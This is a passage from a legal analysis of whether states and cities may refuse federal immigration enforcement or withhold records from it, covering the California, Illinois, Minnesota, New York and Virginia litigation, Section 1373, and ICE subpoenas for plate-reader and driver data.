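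It's plausible that an arrest inside a jail is safer than one on the street, and that officers are safer when they know who owns the car they have stopped. But the department's New York brief supports the second point with officials' statements, not figures on injuries before and after the law changed. Danger can help show that a state law obstructs federal enforcement, but it isn't a separate legal ground for striking the law down, and under *Printz* a court may not weigh the federal need against a state's right to refuse. The safety argument is weaker for plate-reader searches than for jail releases, because ICE can find a car through a city's cameras and still have to make the arrest on the street.

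### Where the two positions part

Both sides accept that Congress can't make a local officer run a plate search for ICE. They disagree about whether it can make a city hand over records its cameras have already stored. The department would treat that as providing information, but a city would object that it is unpaid work for a federal program.

Sanctuary jurisdictions and the department also disagree about the statutes that permit cooperation. The jurisdictions say that Congress left the choice to them, while the department says that Congress expected cooperation and that a state can't use its choice to defeat the federal scheme.

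Whether a sanctuary law discriminates against the federal government depends on which agencies count as similar to ICE, and that is disputed. Many sanctuary laws are vulnerable to challenge if any police force that searches for people counts, but if only another agency that enforces civil immigration law counts, there is no agency to compare ICE with.

The final disagreement is about how far a state's control over its data extends. The state's position is strongest when it gives orders to its own employees, weaker when it restricts its vendor or another state's police, and weakest when it threatens to prosecute a federal agent for sharing a record.

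## Whether refusing staff and joint operations counts as obstruction

When local police stop helping ICE, its agents have to do more of the work, and arrests become slower and more expensive. The Justice Department says this refusal is obstruction. Federal courts have considered that argument since Trump's first term. The leading decision concerns three laws that California passed in 2017 to protect immigrants from an expected increase in enforcement.

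### Three California laws

SB 54, the best known of the three, bars state and local police from asking about immigration status, holding people on detainers, or assisting immigration authorities in certain activities. Unless a person has been convicted of a listed crime, police also may not give ICE the person's release date, or hand the person over without a judicial warrant or a judge's finding of probable cause.

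The other two laws concerned employers and detention facilities rather than the police. AB 450 required employers to warn workers before federal inspections of employment records, and barred them from voluntarily letting immigration agents into nonpublic parts of a workplace. AB 103 required the state's attorney general to inspect facilities, including private ones, that hold people for immigration proceedings.

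The Justice Department sued California in March 2018 and asked for a preliminary injunction. The trial judge mostly refused, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, mostly agreed. Judge Milan Smith conceded in *United States v. State of California* (2019) that SB 54 makes federal officers' jobs harder. The government had told the court that an arrest in public generally takes five officers.

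Smith adopted the trial judge's answer that SB 54 made enforcement harder only compared with having local police help, and the federal government had no right to that help. In the trial judge's words, "refusing to help is not the same as impeding." If it were, federal lawyers could use obstacle preemption to get the local labor that the anti-commandeering rule denies them.

Smith also reasoned that in an ordinary preemption case, striking down the state law removes the obstacle. Without SB 54, however, California's police could still decline to help, because federal law allows them to help but doesn't require it. The government said Congress had expected states to cooperate. Smith thought this was probably true, but that Congress had not required cooperation and could not.

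This second argument works only if the choice to help ICE belongs to the state rather than to each sheriff. Some California sheriffs would help ICE if state law let them, so striking down SB 54 would have made a difference.

The government also had a precedent for treating a state's decision about its own affairs as an obstacle. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Smith grouped that case with others where a state had set up a scheme that conflicted with the federal one. The distinction between the Massachusetts law and SB 54 seems right, judging by their effects. Massachusetts was putting economic pressure on private companies when Congress had left it to the president to adjust sanctions on Burma, whereas SB 54 only tells California's own officers what to do.

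California lost on part of AB 103. The law made inspectors review how immigration detainees had been arrested and transferred, which no other inspection in the state required. The trial judge had allowed the requirement because the burden was small, but Smith held that intergovernmental immunity has no exception for small burdens if only the federal government bears them. The trial judge had also blocked AB 450's ban on employers' voluntary consent, and California didn't appeal. The state could therefore withhold its own officers' help but couldn't make private employers withhold theirs.

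The Ninth Circuit was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that the government would probably lose. The Justice Department (2019) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the anti-commandeering rule didn't protect SB 54. The Court's docket for *United States v. California* (2019) shows that the justices declined in June 2020, which set no precedent, and that Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would have heard the case. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, pointed out that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning had "obvious implications" for other federal laws that states might not want to help enforce.

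### Illinois and its own counties

An Illinois case addressed the gap in Smith's argument because it involved local governments that wanted to keep working with ICE. McHenry and Kankakee counties had earned millions of dollars by holding immigration detainees in their jails. In 2021, Illinois banned such contracts and required counties to end existing ones by January 1, 2022. A federal judge dismissed the counties' lawsuit against the state, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal.

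Federal law authorizes detention agreements with any state "or political subdivision". In *McHenry County v. Kwame Raoul* (2022), Judge Hamilton rejected the counties' argument that "or" let them sign these agreements without their state's permission. He found one word far too little to support that reading, because courts expect Congress to be clear before it interferes with a state's control over its counties. The statute also refers to "cooperative" agreements, and Hamilton thought it would make no sense for a law based on cooperation to override a state's decision not to cooperate.

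The counties' immunity argument failed because Illinois had given orders only to its own agencies and localities. ICE could still hold people in its own facilities or pay a private company to do so. By contrast, Hamilton said a state law barring private businesses from selling food to immigration detention centers would be invalid.

*McHenry* is in one respect stronger than the California ruling, because the court issued a final decision dismissing the counties' claims rather than a prediction of who would win. It should also carry a lot of weight in the Justice Department's pending appeal over Illinois's sanctuary laws, which is before the same court. But Hamilton found it unnecessary to decide Illinois's argument that the federal detention statutes failed *Murphy*'s private-actor test.

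A state can forbid its counties to cooperate with federal agencies or require them to do so. Hamilton relied on a 2018 decision that let Texas forbid its cities to limit cooperation with ICE. A city council that wants to refuse cooperation is therefore safest in a state that supports refusal.

### The lawsuits of Trump's second term

Since 2025, the Justice Department has sued many more states, counties and cities. Besides dismissing the suits over Illinois, Minnesota and New York's driver records, federal trial judges dismissed these five in 2026. The last column gives each case's status in the fall, according to ILRC.

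| Defendant | Dismissed | Main reason | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado and Denver | March 31 | Federal law leaves local help voluntary | Tenth Circuit |
| Boston | May 28 | No standing: state law already forbids holding people on detainers | First Circuit |
| Newark, Jersey City, Paterson and Hoboken | June 24 | No standing: a New Jersey directive already sets similar limits | Third Circuit |
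| Washtenaw County, Michigan | August 21 | Detainers are requests, and cooperation is optional | None listed |
| Rochester, New York | September 1 | The city only declined to lend its own staff | None listed |

The Colorado case involved four state laws and two Denver laws, according to Newsday (2026). Judge Gordon Gallagher wrote that the federal government was trying to dictate what state and city officials could do. He reasoned that requiring Colorado to honor detainers would make it pay for federal enforcement and lose control of its own budget. Denver also limits federal agents' access to its jails. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Sanctuary Laws Survive Trump Administration Challenge* (2026), Gallagher thought that forcing the city to let agents use its buildings would also violate the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from occupying state and local property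 without paying for it.

Rochester's case is closer to a joint operation. In 2025 the city's police department issued a mutual aid order requiring a supervisor to approve emergency calls for assistance, and it changed its instructions for answering calls from DHS. The Justice Department added both to its complaint. The court held that these rules governed Rochester's officials and gave no orders to federal ones. The government also couldn't identify anyone in a similar position whom the city treated better because they weren't federal. If other courts follow this ruling, a city can refuse to help federal agents in the field as well as to enter formal partnerships.

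Boston and the New Jersey cities won on narrower grounds. The judges found that striking down the city rules wouldn't help the federal government much, because state rules would still stop local officers from doing most of what ICE wanted. These rulings make a city rule harder to challenge when state law duplicates it, but they don't decide whether a city or state may refuse to help.

Reports conflict on the federal government's June 2025 suit against Los Angeles over the city's sanctuary ordinance. ILRC lists the case as ongoing, with no ruling on the city's request to dismiss it, so it shouldn't count as a win for either side.

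The trial judges have ruled very consistently on refusals to help. But because they rely on the same few Supreme Court precedents, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent rulings would be. If the Supreme Court narrowed *Printz* or *Murphy*, it would weaken most of these decisions at once.

### Leaving an agreement and setting its terms

287(g) agreements, the most formal kind of joint operation, have spread quickly. The Legal Aid Justice Center (2026), a Virginia legal-aid group, describes an "unprecedented expansion" of task force agreements in the state since 2025. These agreements let local officers enforce immigration law during ordinary police work.

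The federal statute does not require any state or locality to sign an agreement for its officers to carry out immigration functions. It also lets local officers carry out those functions only "to the extent consistent with State and local law", a passage the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota quotes. Both the statute and *McHenry* therefore support a state's power to ban these agreements. New York passed such a ban, and in August 2026 a court declined to block it.

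Virginia's legislature allowed existing agreements to continue if they included a dozen conditions by September 1, 2026, and declared the rest void. One condition, in *Section 15.2-1726.1* of the Virginia Code, is that ICE not use "any surveillance technology" for immigration enforcement in Virginia or to monitor the state's residents. This condition covers face recognition, fingerprint scanning, license plate readers, devices that imitate cell towers to locate phones, and phone location databases. Other conditions require ICE to identify participating agents in advance and limit enforcement at schools, courthouses and polling places.

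The surveillance condition extends beyond local officers' work for ICE and operations under the agreement, so a sheriff who wanted to keep a partnership would need ICE to stop using plate readers anywhere in the state. Sabino and Burness (2026), in *Virginia Is Poised to Ban ICE Contracts*, thought the Trump administration would probably reject the terms, which would turn them into a ban. In comments published by the Virginia House of Delegates, two Virginia police associations questioned whether the state had authority to restrict federal use of technology that its own police use every day.

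On August 31, Judge Robert Payne blocked most of the law. Schmidt (2026), in *Federal judge blocks new Virginia limits on existing local ICE agreements*, reports his two main reasons. Payne thought the law probably violated the Contract Clause, which limits a state's power to undermine existing contracts, because it substantially impaired the agreements without being reasonably tailored to an important public purpose. He also thought it directly regulated federal officers. But he let Virginia stop localities that had never had a 287(g) agreement from signing one, so he accepted part of the state's power to refuse.

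Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, replied that the conditions applied to localities, not to ICE. Localities in Virginia have only the powers the legislature gives them, so he argued that the legislature could change or withdraw their power to make contracts.

On November 23, the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, allowed Virginia to enforce its 287(g) law, according to WTVR's *Appeals court issues split ruling on 2 Virginia laws governing ICE conduct* (2026). The same panel kept the block on a separate law restricting masks for ICE officers, according to All Virginia News' *Federal appeals court lets Virginia limit local ICE cooperation* (2026). Both appeals were from preliminary injunctions, so the lawsuit isn't over.

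The two results are consistent because a federal agent who breaks the mask law faces a criminal charge whether or not ICE has agreed to anything. Under the 287(g) law, ICE can reject the conditions and keep using its plate readers, though it loses its local partners.

Charles (2026), in *Court Slaps Down Virginia's ICE Mask Ban*, calls the ruling a "dangerous workaround" for Democrats. The complaint has some merit, because a state that can't regulate ICE directly could offer its help in return for control over matters unrelated to that help, and the surveillance condition looks a lot like such a trade. Still, if Virginia may refuse every 287(g) agreement, it's hard to see how an offer that ICE can turn down leaves it worse off.

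Existing agreements are the harder case, because ICE had already made plans around them. Illinois told its counties to give 30 days' notice under the termination clauses already in their contracts. Virginia declared agreements void if they lacked its new terms, which is more open to a Contract Clause challenge. A state that wants to end existing partnerships would do better to follow Illinois's approach.

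A state may not always be able to end its counties' existing agreements with ICE. New Mexico passed a law in February 2026 that bans 287(g) agreements and local contracts for immigration detention. The state alleges that while the legislature was considering the bill, ICE and Otero County rewrote their detention contract so that only ICE could end it. The Justice Department has sued over the law and New Mexico has countersued over the contract, according to ILRC, and both claims are pending. If the contract stands, other willing counties could try to protect their agreements in the same way before a state acts.

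### Plate searches, task forces and intelligence centers

The reasoning in these rulings applies easily to an officer searching a surveillance database for ICE, though none of them involved such a search. A police chief who forbids these searches is directing the department's own staff, as California and Rochester did with theirs. The ban may delay ICE in finding a car, but under the California ruling that delay doesn't count as an obstacle.

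A rule's wording matters more than its legality. Federal law lets local officers cooperate with ICE without a 287(g) agreement, so a state that bans only the agreements leaves officers free to run searches for ICE as a favor. Virginia's law also generally bars state and local officers from assisting civil immigration operations, with exceptions that include judicial warrants and subpoenas. A rule also has to specify which federal agencies it covers. Rochester's restrictions name ICE, CBP, and Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that investigates crimes.

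Most sanctuary laws are limited because they still allow help with criminal cases. If a federal agent asks for a license plate search in a drug investigation, the local officer can run it and may have no way of knowing whether the agency will later use the result for a deportation.

Joint task forces take local officers further from their own chain of command. In the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, local police work alongside federal agents under FBI direction, usually with security clearances and temporary federal authority. San Francisco's police left their task force in 2017. Portland, Oregon, left in 2005, later returned, and left again in 2019. In both cities, critics worried that officers working for the FBI might not follow stricter local rules on gathering information about people not suspected of a crime, and that city officials couldn't properly supervise those officers.

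Recalling officers from a task force is easy to defend under *Printz* and the California ruling, because the city is taking back its own employees and the FBI can continue with its own agents and officers from other departments. The city may lose early warning of a threat, which is a practical reason to be careful about leaving but not a legal argument against it.

A city that keeps its officers on a joint task force but limits what they do is in a less certain legal position than one that withdraws them. If it tells its officers not to run immigration searches while they serve on the task force, it is still instructing its own staff, but federal lawyers could argue that an officer with federal authority is doing federal work, so the rule interferes with a federal operation. The city's argument is much weaker if it tries to ban the whole task force from using face recognition, because it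 is then giving orders to the FBI.

Shared intelligence centers, often called fusion centers, raise similar problems. State or local agencies generally run them, often with federal staff in the same offices. A state can reassign its analysts or stop paying for the center. Gallagher's ruling on Denver's jails suggests that a state could also refuse to provide office space, though he wasn't writing about intelligence centers. But a state can't tell federal analysts what to look up in federal databases or take back records that a federal agency has already copied. Reassigning state analysts also doesn't close any accounts that federal staff hold on state systems. To close those, the state has to restrict access to the records.

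## Whether a state may keep its records from federal agencies

A state that restricts access to its records has to deal with Section 1373, a 1996 provision that comes closer than any other federal law to banning sanctuary policies. Under it, no federal, state or local government body or official may "prohibit, or in any way restrict" another from sending immigration authorities, or receiving from them, "information regarding the citizenship or immigration status, lawful or unlawful, of any individual". The text still names the Immigration and Naturalization Service, whose work DHS took over in 2003.

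As the Congressional Research Service points out, Section 1373 doesn't require anyone to share information. A sheriff may ignore all of ICE's questions but may not forbid a deputy to answer questions about a person's immigration status. In its complaint against Minnesota, the Justice Department says states also may not stop officials from keeping that information or exchanging it with other government bodies. This could affect a city that deletes its camera data after a week.

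Courts ask how much information counts as "regarding" someone's status, and whether the statute can override state law at all. A state keeps its restriction if it wins on either question.

### How much information is "regarding" immigration status

In the New York driver-records case, the Department of Justice (2025) argued that Section 1373 bars the state from restricting immigration agencies' access to DMV information. According to ILRC, the department read the word "regarding" in the statute to include all matters relating to citizenship or immigration status. This reading has some support from a 2018 bankruptcy case, in which the Supreme Court read the similar word "respecting" to cover matters related to a subject as well as the subject itself.

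Eighteen other states and the District of Columbia support New York on appeal and defend a narrower reading in their *Brief of New Jersey, the District of Columbia, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware* (2026). They rely on the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decision about California's SB 54, which read the phrase to mean a person's "legal classification under federal law", such as citizen, permanent resident or visa holder. A release date or a home address isn't a legal classification, so California could tell its police not to share them.

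The narrow reading of Section 1373 is better. Almost any fact about an immigrant could help ICE find or deport that person, so the department's reading has no obvious limit. Congress also knew how to write a broader requirement. Another section of the Immigration and Nationality Act requires federal agencies to hand over information about the "identity and location of aliens", but Section 1373 mentions neither identity nor location.

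Judge Lindsay Jenkins adopted the narrow reading on July 25, 2025, when she dismissed the federal suit against Illinois, Chicago and Cook County. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of her opinion, she found that several of the information-sharing rules did not conflict with Section 1373 because they let employees share a person's legal classification.

Judge Anne Nardacci reached a similar result on December 23, 2025, when she dismissed the challenge to New York's Green Light Law. This case was harder because the records contain more facts that hint at immigration status. The New York State Assembly's *Driver's License Access and Privacy Act*, an amended version of the bill, lists the protected fields, including the applicant's photo, Social Security number, place of birth, country of origin and employer. Nardacci still rejected the department's broad reading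 of the federal statute. The California Attorney General, whose state joined the brief supporting New York, says she held that the statute covers only information about citizenship or immigration status.

New York also had an advantage that many states lack, because its law bars its DMV from asking applicants for a standard license about their citizenship or immigration status. The federal department was therefore using a statute about status information to try to get access to files that generally shouldn't contain that information.

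Nardacci also rejected the claim that the law was an obstacle to federal enforcement. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of New York*, she held that a state law isn't preempted just because it might upset federal enforcement priorities. That principle comes from *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), in which the Supreme Court explained that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the preferences of federal officers.

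On appeal, the department is still challenging the rule that the DMV must warn people when ICE asks for their records. It argues that Congress never contemplated such warnings. The states supporting New York answer that nothing in the immigration statute forbids them, and that the notice reveals only which agency made a request. They also note that immigrants must receive notice of the charges against them in some federal proceedings. That comparison is weak, since someone who receives charges already knows about the case, while the DMV's letter may arrive before ICE has found the person. But the states' answer to the department's harboring argument is strong, because the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, explained in 2020 that complying with the Green Light Law doesn't require state employees to harbor anyone.

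### When a rule restricts status information itself

In the Illinois case, Jenkins also upheld a provision of Chicago's ordinance that directly restricted the sharing of citizenship or immigration status, although Section 1373 protects such sharing on any reading, including the narrow one.

Jenkins relied on *Murphy*, the sports betting case, which held that a federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private actors. Section 1373 gives instructions only to governments and their officials, so she concluded that it doesn't regulate private actors in either its language or its effect and can't displace a state or local law. If she's right, a broad reading of "regarding" wouldn't change that result.

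Jenkins followed the Ninth Circuit's California ruling in rejecting the department's obstacle argument. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Court Rejects Trump Lawsuit Challenging Illinois Sanctuary Policies* (2025) reproduces the passage in which she quotes that ruling. She allowed the department to amend its complaint, but it didn't, and she entered final judgment in August 2025.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, applied *Murphy* this way before Jenkins did. In *Ocean County Board of Commissioners v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2021), Ocean County had sued New Jersey over a directive limiting what local police could share with immigration authorities. The court ruled for the state, calling Section 1373 "a clear prohibition on state action" and holding that *Murphy*'s requirements apply to every type of preemption. This is the most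 important precedent for the states because, unlike the trial court decisions, it binds other judges.

The Third Circuit held that Section 1373 couldn't preempt New Jersey's directive. In 2018, some trial judges had gone further and held the statute unconstitutional in cases that Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco brought over federal grants, but the appeals courts resolved those cases without deciding whether the statute was valid. For a city that wants to restrict its records, the difference is small, because a federal ban that can't override the city's rule is not much use to ICE, whether or not a court has struck it down.

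Judge Eric Tostrud's dismissal of the Minnesota case on July 20, 2026, is the most detailed of the recent rulings. The case concerned four state laws about driver and vehicle data. Three of them protect people with "noncompliant" licenses, which the federal government doesn't accept as identification under the REAL ID Act. Applicants can get these licenses without proving that they are in the country lawfully, but citizens can hold them too.

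| Minnesota rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| User certification | Anyone who requests data on these drivers, other than the driver, must promise not to use it for civil immigration enforcement or pass it to an agency that mainly enforces immigration law |
| Sharing with other agencies | State, local and some federal agencies may receive data other than immigration status, on similar conditions |
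| Immigration agencies | Federal agencies that mainly enforce immigration law get nothing on these drivers without a judge's warrant or order |
| Audits | Every subscriber to the state's driver and vehicle records must audit its own use and security each year |

The parties argued at length about whether these laws conflicted with Section 1373. Judge Tostrud of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota didn't decide that question. His opinion follows *Ocean County* and gives the "straightforward answer" that Section 1373 has no preemptive force because it doesn't regulate private actors.

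Tostrud also explained why the department's reading would violate the anti-commandeering rule. If Minnesota couldn't restrict its employees' contact with ICE, it couldn't limit how much of their working day they spent helping ICE. A records clerk could decide to send files to ICE every afternoon, and the clerk's supervisors, the governor and the legislature couldn't stop it. Tostrud quoted the Seventh Circuit's warning in one of the grant cases that power would move from local policymakers to "line-level employees".

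This answers the department's claim that Section 1373 merely protects voluntary cooperation. The clerk can choose whether to cooperate, but the state, which employs the clerk and pays for the database, has no choice.

Courts often presume that Congress didn't mean to displace a state's traditional powers. The states supporting New York want the Second Circuit to apply that presumption because licensing drivers is traditionally a state job. In the Minnesota case, Tostrud assumed that it didn't apply, since immigration enforcement has long been a federal subject, but he still ruled for the state.

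### The case for the statute

The ruling most favorable to the department is the Second Circuit's 1999 decision, which upheld Section 1373 against New York City because the statute left cooperation voluntary. That reasoning looks weak after *Murphy*, but the Supreme Court didn't mention Section 1373 in *Murphy*, and the 1999 decision is still a precedent of the court that will decide the Green Light appeal. New York's safest argument is that its law doesn't restrict status information, because the judges could accept that argument without deciding how much of the 1999 decision is still good law.

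The Second Circuit's 1999 decision didn't settle whether Section 1373 could override a general confidentiality policy that a city needed to do its ordinary work. New York could argue that it needs such a policy because people won't apply for licenses if they expect the DMV to pass their details to ICE. The states' brief cites a study that found hit-and-run accidents in California fell by about 4,000 a year after the state began licensing undocumented drivers. The study is good evidence for issuing the licenses, but it doesn't show how many fewer people would apply without the privacy rules. The Green Light Law also isn't a purely general policy, since part of it explicitly concerns immigration agencies.

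In a newer defense of Section 1373, the Center for Immigration Studies argues that the statute regulates states "as the owners of data bases", just as the driver privacy law did in *Reno v. Condon*. But the law in *Condon* also covered private resellers, whereas Section 1373 applies only to governments.

The department could also ask the Supreme Court to hold that demands for information are exempt from the anti-commandeering rule, a question the Court left open in *Printz*. Winning that might not be enough, because the department would still need the Court to relax *Murphy*'s private-actor requirement or find that Section 1373 somehow meets it.

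### Rules that bind every requester

A data restriction that survives Section 1373 can still fail under intergovernmental immunity, which bars states from discriminating against the federal government. Minnesota's certification rule passed this test because it covers any "data requester". An insurance company, a police department in Wisconsin and the FBI must all promise not to use the data for civil immigration enforcement before they get it.

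The audit rule passed for the same reason. It covers all subscribers, whether private companies or government agencies. The federal government hadn't even alleged that it was a subscriber.

A rule that burdens only one user in practice isn't discriminatory unless someone in a similar position gets better treatment. Minnesota's ban on using records for civil immigration enforcement applies to everyone on paper, but only federal immigration agencies lose much by it, because only the federal government enforces that law. Jenkins doubted that any better-treated party existed in Illinois, and Tostrud found that the department hadn't identified one for the Minnesota cities' and sheriff's policies.

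Tostrud illustrated this with a county road that serves only a federal detention center. The county would discriminate if it limited federal vehicles to 10 miles an hour while letting everyone else drive at 60. But if a flood destroyed the road, it's hard to see how declining to rebuild it would be discrimination.

A state database differs from the road after the flood in this example because it already exists and other people are using it. Minnesota's rule for immigration agencies is therefore its weakest rule. Unlike the certification rule, it names only federal agencies, and it denies them all data on these drivers unless a judge has approved the request. Tostrud didn't separately discuss the difference between the two rules.

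Minnesota can reply that it doesn't let other agencies use the data for civil immigration enforcement either. That reply works well when ICE wants to deport someone for being in the country unlawfully. It works less well when ICE's criminal investigators are looking for a smuggler, because a state detective on the same case could get the driver's file without a warrant and the federal investigator couldn't. A state can reduce this risk by basing its rule on the purpose of a request rather than on which agency makes it.

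Tostrud gave another reason to reject the discrimination claims. If refusing to help ICE counted as discrimination, states would have to help, but under the anti-commandeering rule they don't have to. The Ninth Circuit made the same argument about California. The argument is convincing for a rule that only withholds a state's records, but it shouldn't protect every condition a state attaches when it shares them.

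New York's certification rule raises that problem because it still applies after a federal agency has the records. Nardacci held that the challenged provisions govern how state officials distribute DMV information and "do not directly regulate the federal government", as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s ‘Green Light Law’ Survives Constitutional Challenge* (2025) quotes her. Her description is true of the instruction to the DMV to collect the certification, but it is less persuasive about the felony penalty for a federal officer who violates the certification.

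### One plate read and one driver file

The reasoning in these three rulings is easy to apply to plate readers, although none of the cases involved them. Suppose a city's camera photographs a car at an intersection and records the plate number, time and place with the image. The city refuses to give the record to ICE.

On the narrow reading of Section 1373, this record is far from being information "regarding" immigration status. None of its four entries gives anyone's citizenship or even names a person, and the driver may not be the registered owner. On the broad reading, the department could argue that the record relates to immigration status because ICE is looking for someone it already believes is deportable. But in that case ICE knows the person's status and lacks only the location.

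The record would be slightly closer to what the statute covers if the plate had matched the "Immigration Violator" hotlist and the system had saved the alert, because the alert is some evidence of a person's immigration status. But ICE supplied the hotlist entry, so it would learn from the city only where and when the camera recorded the car.

Even if a court decided that Section 1373 covered the plate record, the city could rely on *Ocean County* and the *Murphy* argument. ICE would have to defeat both defenses, and even then Section 1373 would only stop the city from forbidding an employee to send the record. It doesn't require the city to hand over the record, create an account for ICE, or search its cameras.

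If a broad reading made license plate records count as immigration information, federal lawyers could argue that a rule requiring the records to be deleted after seven days unlawfully restricts officials from keeping them. An ordinary privacy rule that applies to every car in the city would then become the subject of a federal immigration dispute. This is another reason to doubt that Congress meant the phrase so broadly.

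The wording of the city's rule could affect whether it passes the discrimination test. The city could require every outside user to certify that a search isn't for civil immigration enforcement and to audit its searches each year. That rule would closely resemble the Minnesota rules that Tostrud upheld. A rule that only denies ICE access would be more like Minnesota's rule for immigration agencies, which also survived but is easier to attack.

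A driver's license file may contain a name, an address, a photo and a place of birth. The first three can be treated like the plate record, because they help ICE identify and find someone but don't reveal the person's legal classification.

Place of birth is a harder case. A foreign birthplace doesn't establish anyone's status, since someone born in Lima could be a naturalized citizen, a permanent resident, a tourist who overstayed, or an American whose parents were living in Peru. But a driver born in Ohio is almost always a citizen, so it's hard to argue that the field has nothing to do with citizenship. The states' brief uses a test from the trial judge in *Ocean County*, who asked whether information "directly" relates to immigration status. Place of birth probably doesn't relate to it that directly, and Nardacci's ruling lets New York withhold it. Still, of everything in the file, place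 of birth gives the department its best chance of winning on the first question.

If the department won on that question, the outcome might depend on which state held the file. Pennsylvania would still be protected, because under *Ocean County* Section 1373 couldn't preempt the state's rule. That defense would be much less certain in New York because of the 1999 precedent.

If the file also showed that the license expires on the same day as the driver's visa, it would contain information about immigration status on any reading, and the state would have to rely entirely on *Murphy*, as Chicago did. States can avoid some of this risk by not collecting the information, as New York does with standard licenses, but for REAL ID licenses, federal standards require them to check that the applicant is in the country lawfully.

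Boston instead wrote its ordinance to preserve compliance with Section 1373. For that reason, the judge who dismissed the federal suit against the city in May 2026 found that its limits on sharing release dates and some personal details didn't conflict with the statute. A city gives up little by including such a clause if it only wants to protect plate records, but the clause may allow disclosure of immigration status that the city also wants to keep from ICE.

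Winning under Section 1373 also doesn't put the records beyond the reach of a warrant, a court order or, in some cases, a subpoena.

### Where the appeals stand

Most of these rulings come from trial courts, and nearly all of them are about immigration, so they are less useful to a city that wants to keep its plate data from the FBI or the Drug Enforcement Administration. Section 1373 would be less of an obstacle for that city, because it covers only information regarding citizenship or immigration status, which usually has little to do with a drug or robbery investigation. But the discrimination claim against the city would be stronger, because state police also investigate drug dealers and bank robbers, and the FBI could easily find a similar agency that the city treats better.

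The three main cases were all still on appeal in late November 2026, according to ILRC's tracker:

- **Second Circuit:** the department appealed the Green Light ruling in February 2026.
- **Seventh Circuit:** the department appealed the Illinois ruling in October 2025, so this is the oldest of the three appeals.
- **Eighth Circuit:** the department appealed the Minnesota ruling on September 18, so this case is at the earliest stage.

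The Seventh Circuit may be the first to decide whether Section 1373 can preempt a rule like Chicago's, which directly restricts status information. In the earlier grant case, it avoided deciding whether the statute was constitutional. Tostrud found no Eighth Circuit decision on intergovernmental immunity, so that court may have to choose among other circuits' approaches when it considers Minnesota's certification and audit rules.

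The Second Circuit has the best opportunity to disagree with *Ocean County*. If it held that Section 1373 can override state law, the statute would bind New York but not New Jersey, and the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take the case.

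## When federal agencies can obtain local data anyway

Most of the limits discussed so far determine whether ICE can browse local records whenever it likes. They offer much less protection against a subpoena or warrant for the movements of one person's car, because the laws that authorize such demands apply to private companies as well as governments.

### From a request to a warrant

The table lists the main instruments from weakest to strongest.

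| Instrument | Who issues it | What the issuer must show | What happens if the city refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Any federal officer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Administrative subpoena | An agency official | Nothing at first; in court, a proper purpose and relevant records | The agency must ask a federal court to enforce it |
| Grand jury subpoena | Federal prosecutors, in the grand jury's name | No probable cause; courts presume it is reasonable | The city must persuade a judge to quash it or risk contempt |
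| Court order | A judge | Depends on the law behind the order | Contempt, unless a higher court pauses the order |
| Judicial warrant | A judge | Probable cause | Agents can search for the records and take them |

Staff may comply with a request because they don't know it has no legal force. *ICE subpoena puts a spotlight on the last emergency migrant shelter* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that in the first six months of Trump's second term, immigration officers entered private areas of New York City shelters or obtained residents' information without a judicial warrant at least five times.

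A city can reduce this risk by sending every demand to its lawyers. Ramsey County, Minnesota, told employees to notify a supervisor and not to hand ICE any documents themselves, "regardless of warrant or subpoena." The Justice Department treated this guidance as a possible sign of obstruction, but a federal district judge in Minnesota found nothing unlawful in it (*In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 2026).

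For immigration enforcement, the most important tool is the administrative subpoena under 8 U.S.C. § 1225(d)(4), which covers documents about any matter "material and relevant" to enforcing immigration law. Connolly (2026) explains in *United States of America v. Delaware Department of Labor* that an agency can investigate on mere suspicion, or just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. However, the ACLU (2025) advises recipients that they face no penalty for refusing unless they disobey a court order to comply.

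If ICE asks a court to enforce a subpoena, it needs to show very little. Under the Third Circuit's test, which Connolly applied, the investigation must have a legitimate purpose and the records must be relevant to it. ICE must not already have the records, must have followed the required procedure, and must not be asking for an unreasonable amount. The recipient can then defeat the subpoena only by proving that enforcement would abuse the court's process, which courts call a heavy burden.

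### Denver and New York in 2020

In January 2020, ICE sent Denver's sheriff subpoenas about three people who were or had recently been in the city's jail. It wanted information including their home and work addresses, identity documents, emergency contacts and bond details. The sheriff refused within days, and ICE went to federal court in February.

In *United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement v. Gomez*, Hegarty (2020) ordered Denver to comply with ICE's subpoenas. The sheriff had argued that ICE was using subpoenas as a weapon against sanctuary cities, which Hegarty considered a political complaint. However, Denver didn't have to supply the three people's biometric data, because ICE admitted that it already had it.

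The sheriff also relied on *Printz*, the handgun case. Hegarty answered that this was "a discrete request for information" and not an ongoing program that made the sheriff report everyone of a certain kind. He said a court might face a harder decision if such subpoenas became regular. Denver didn't appeal and, according to Westword, agreed to turn over the addresses, emergency contacts, bond details and information about current charges.

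*The Immigration Subpoena Power* (Nash, 2025) recounts that New York City at first refused similar subpoenas, then complied after the government went to court. Nash obtained records of thousands of ICE subpoenas and found that ICE regularly subpoenaed state and local police well before Trump took office, and has continued to do so. This undercuts one of Hegarty's premises, the sheriff's claim that the Denver subpoenas were unique in ICE's history. The harder case may therefore already exist. A city that receives these subpoenas every week could argue that together they amount to an ongoing program, though a court might prefer to judge each one separately.

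Nash also found that ICE had tried to use subpoenas for future information and real-time surveillance. A city would have a much better argument against a demand for every sighting of a car over the next month than against a demand for last week's sightings, because the first would require local staff to do ongoing work for ICE.

### Delaware, New York City and Colorado since 2025

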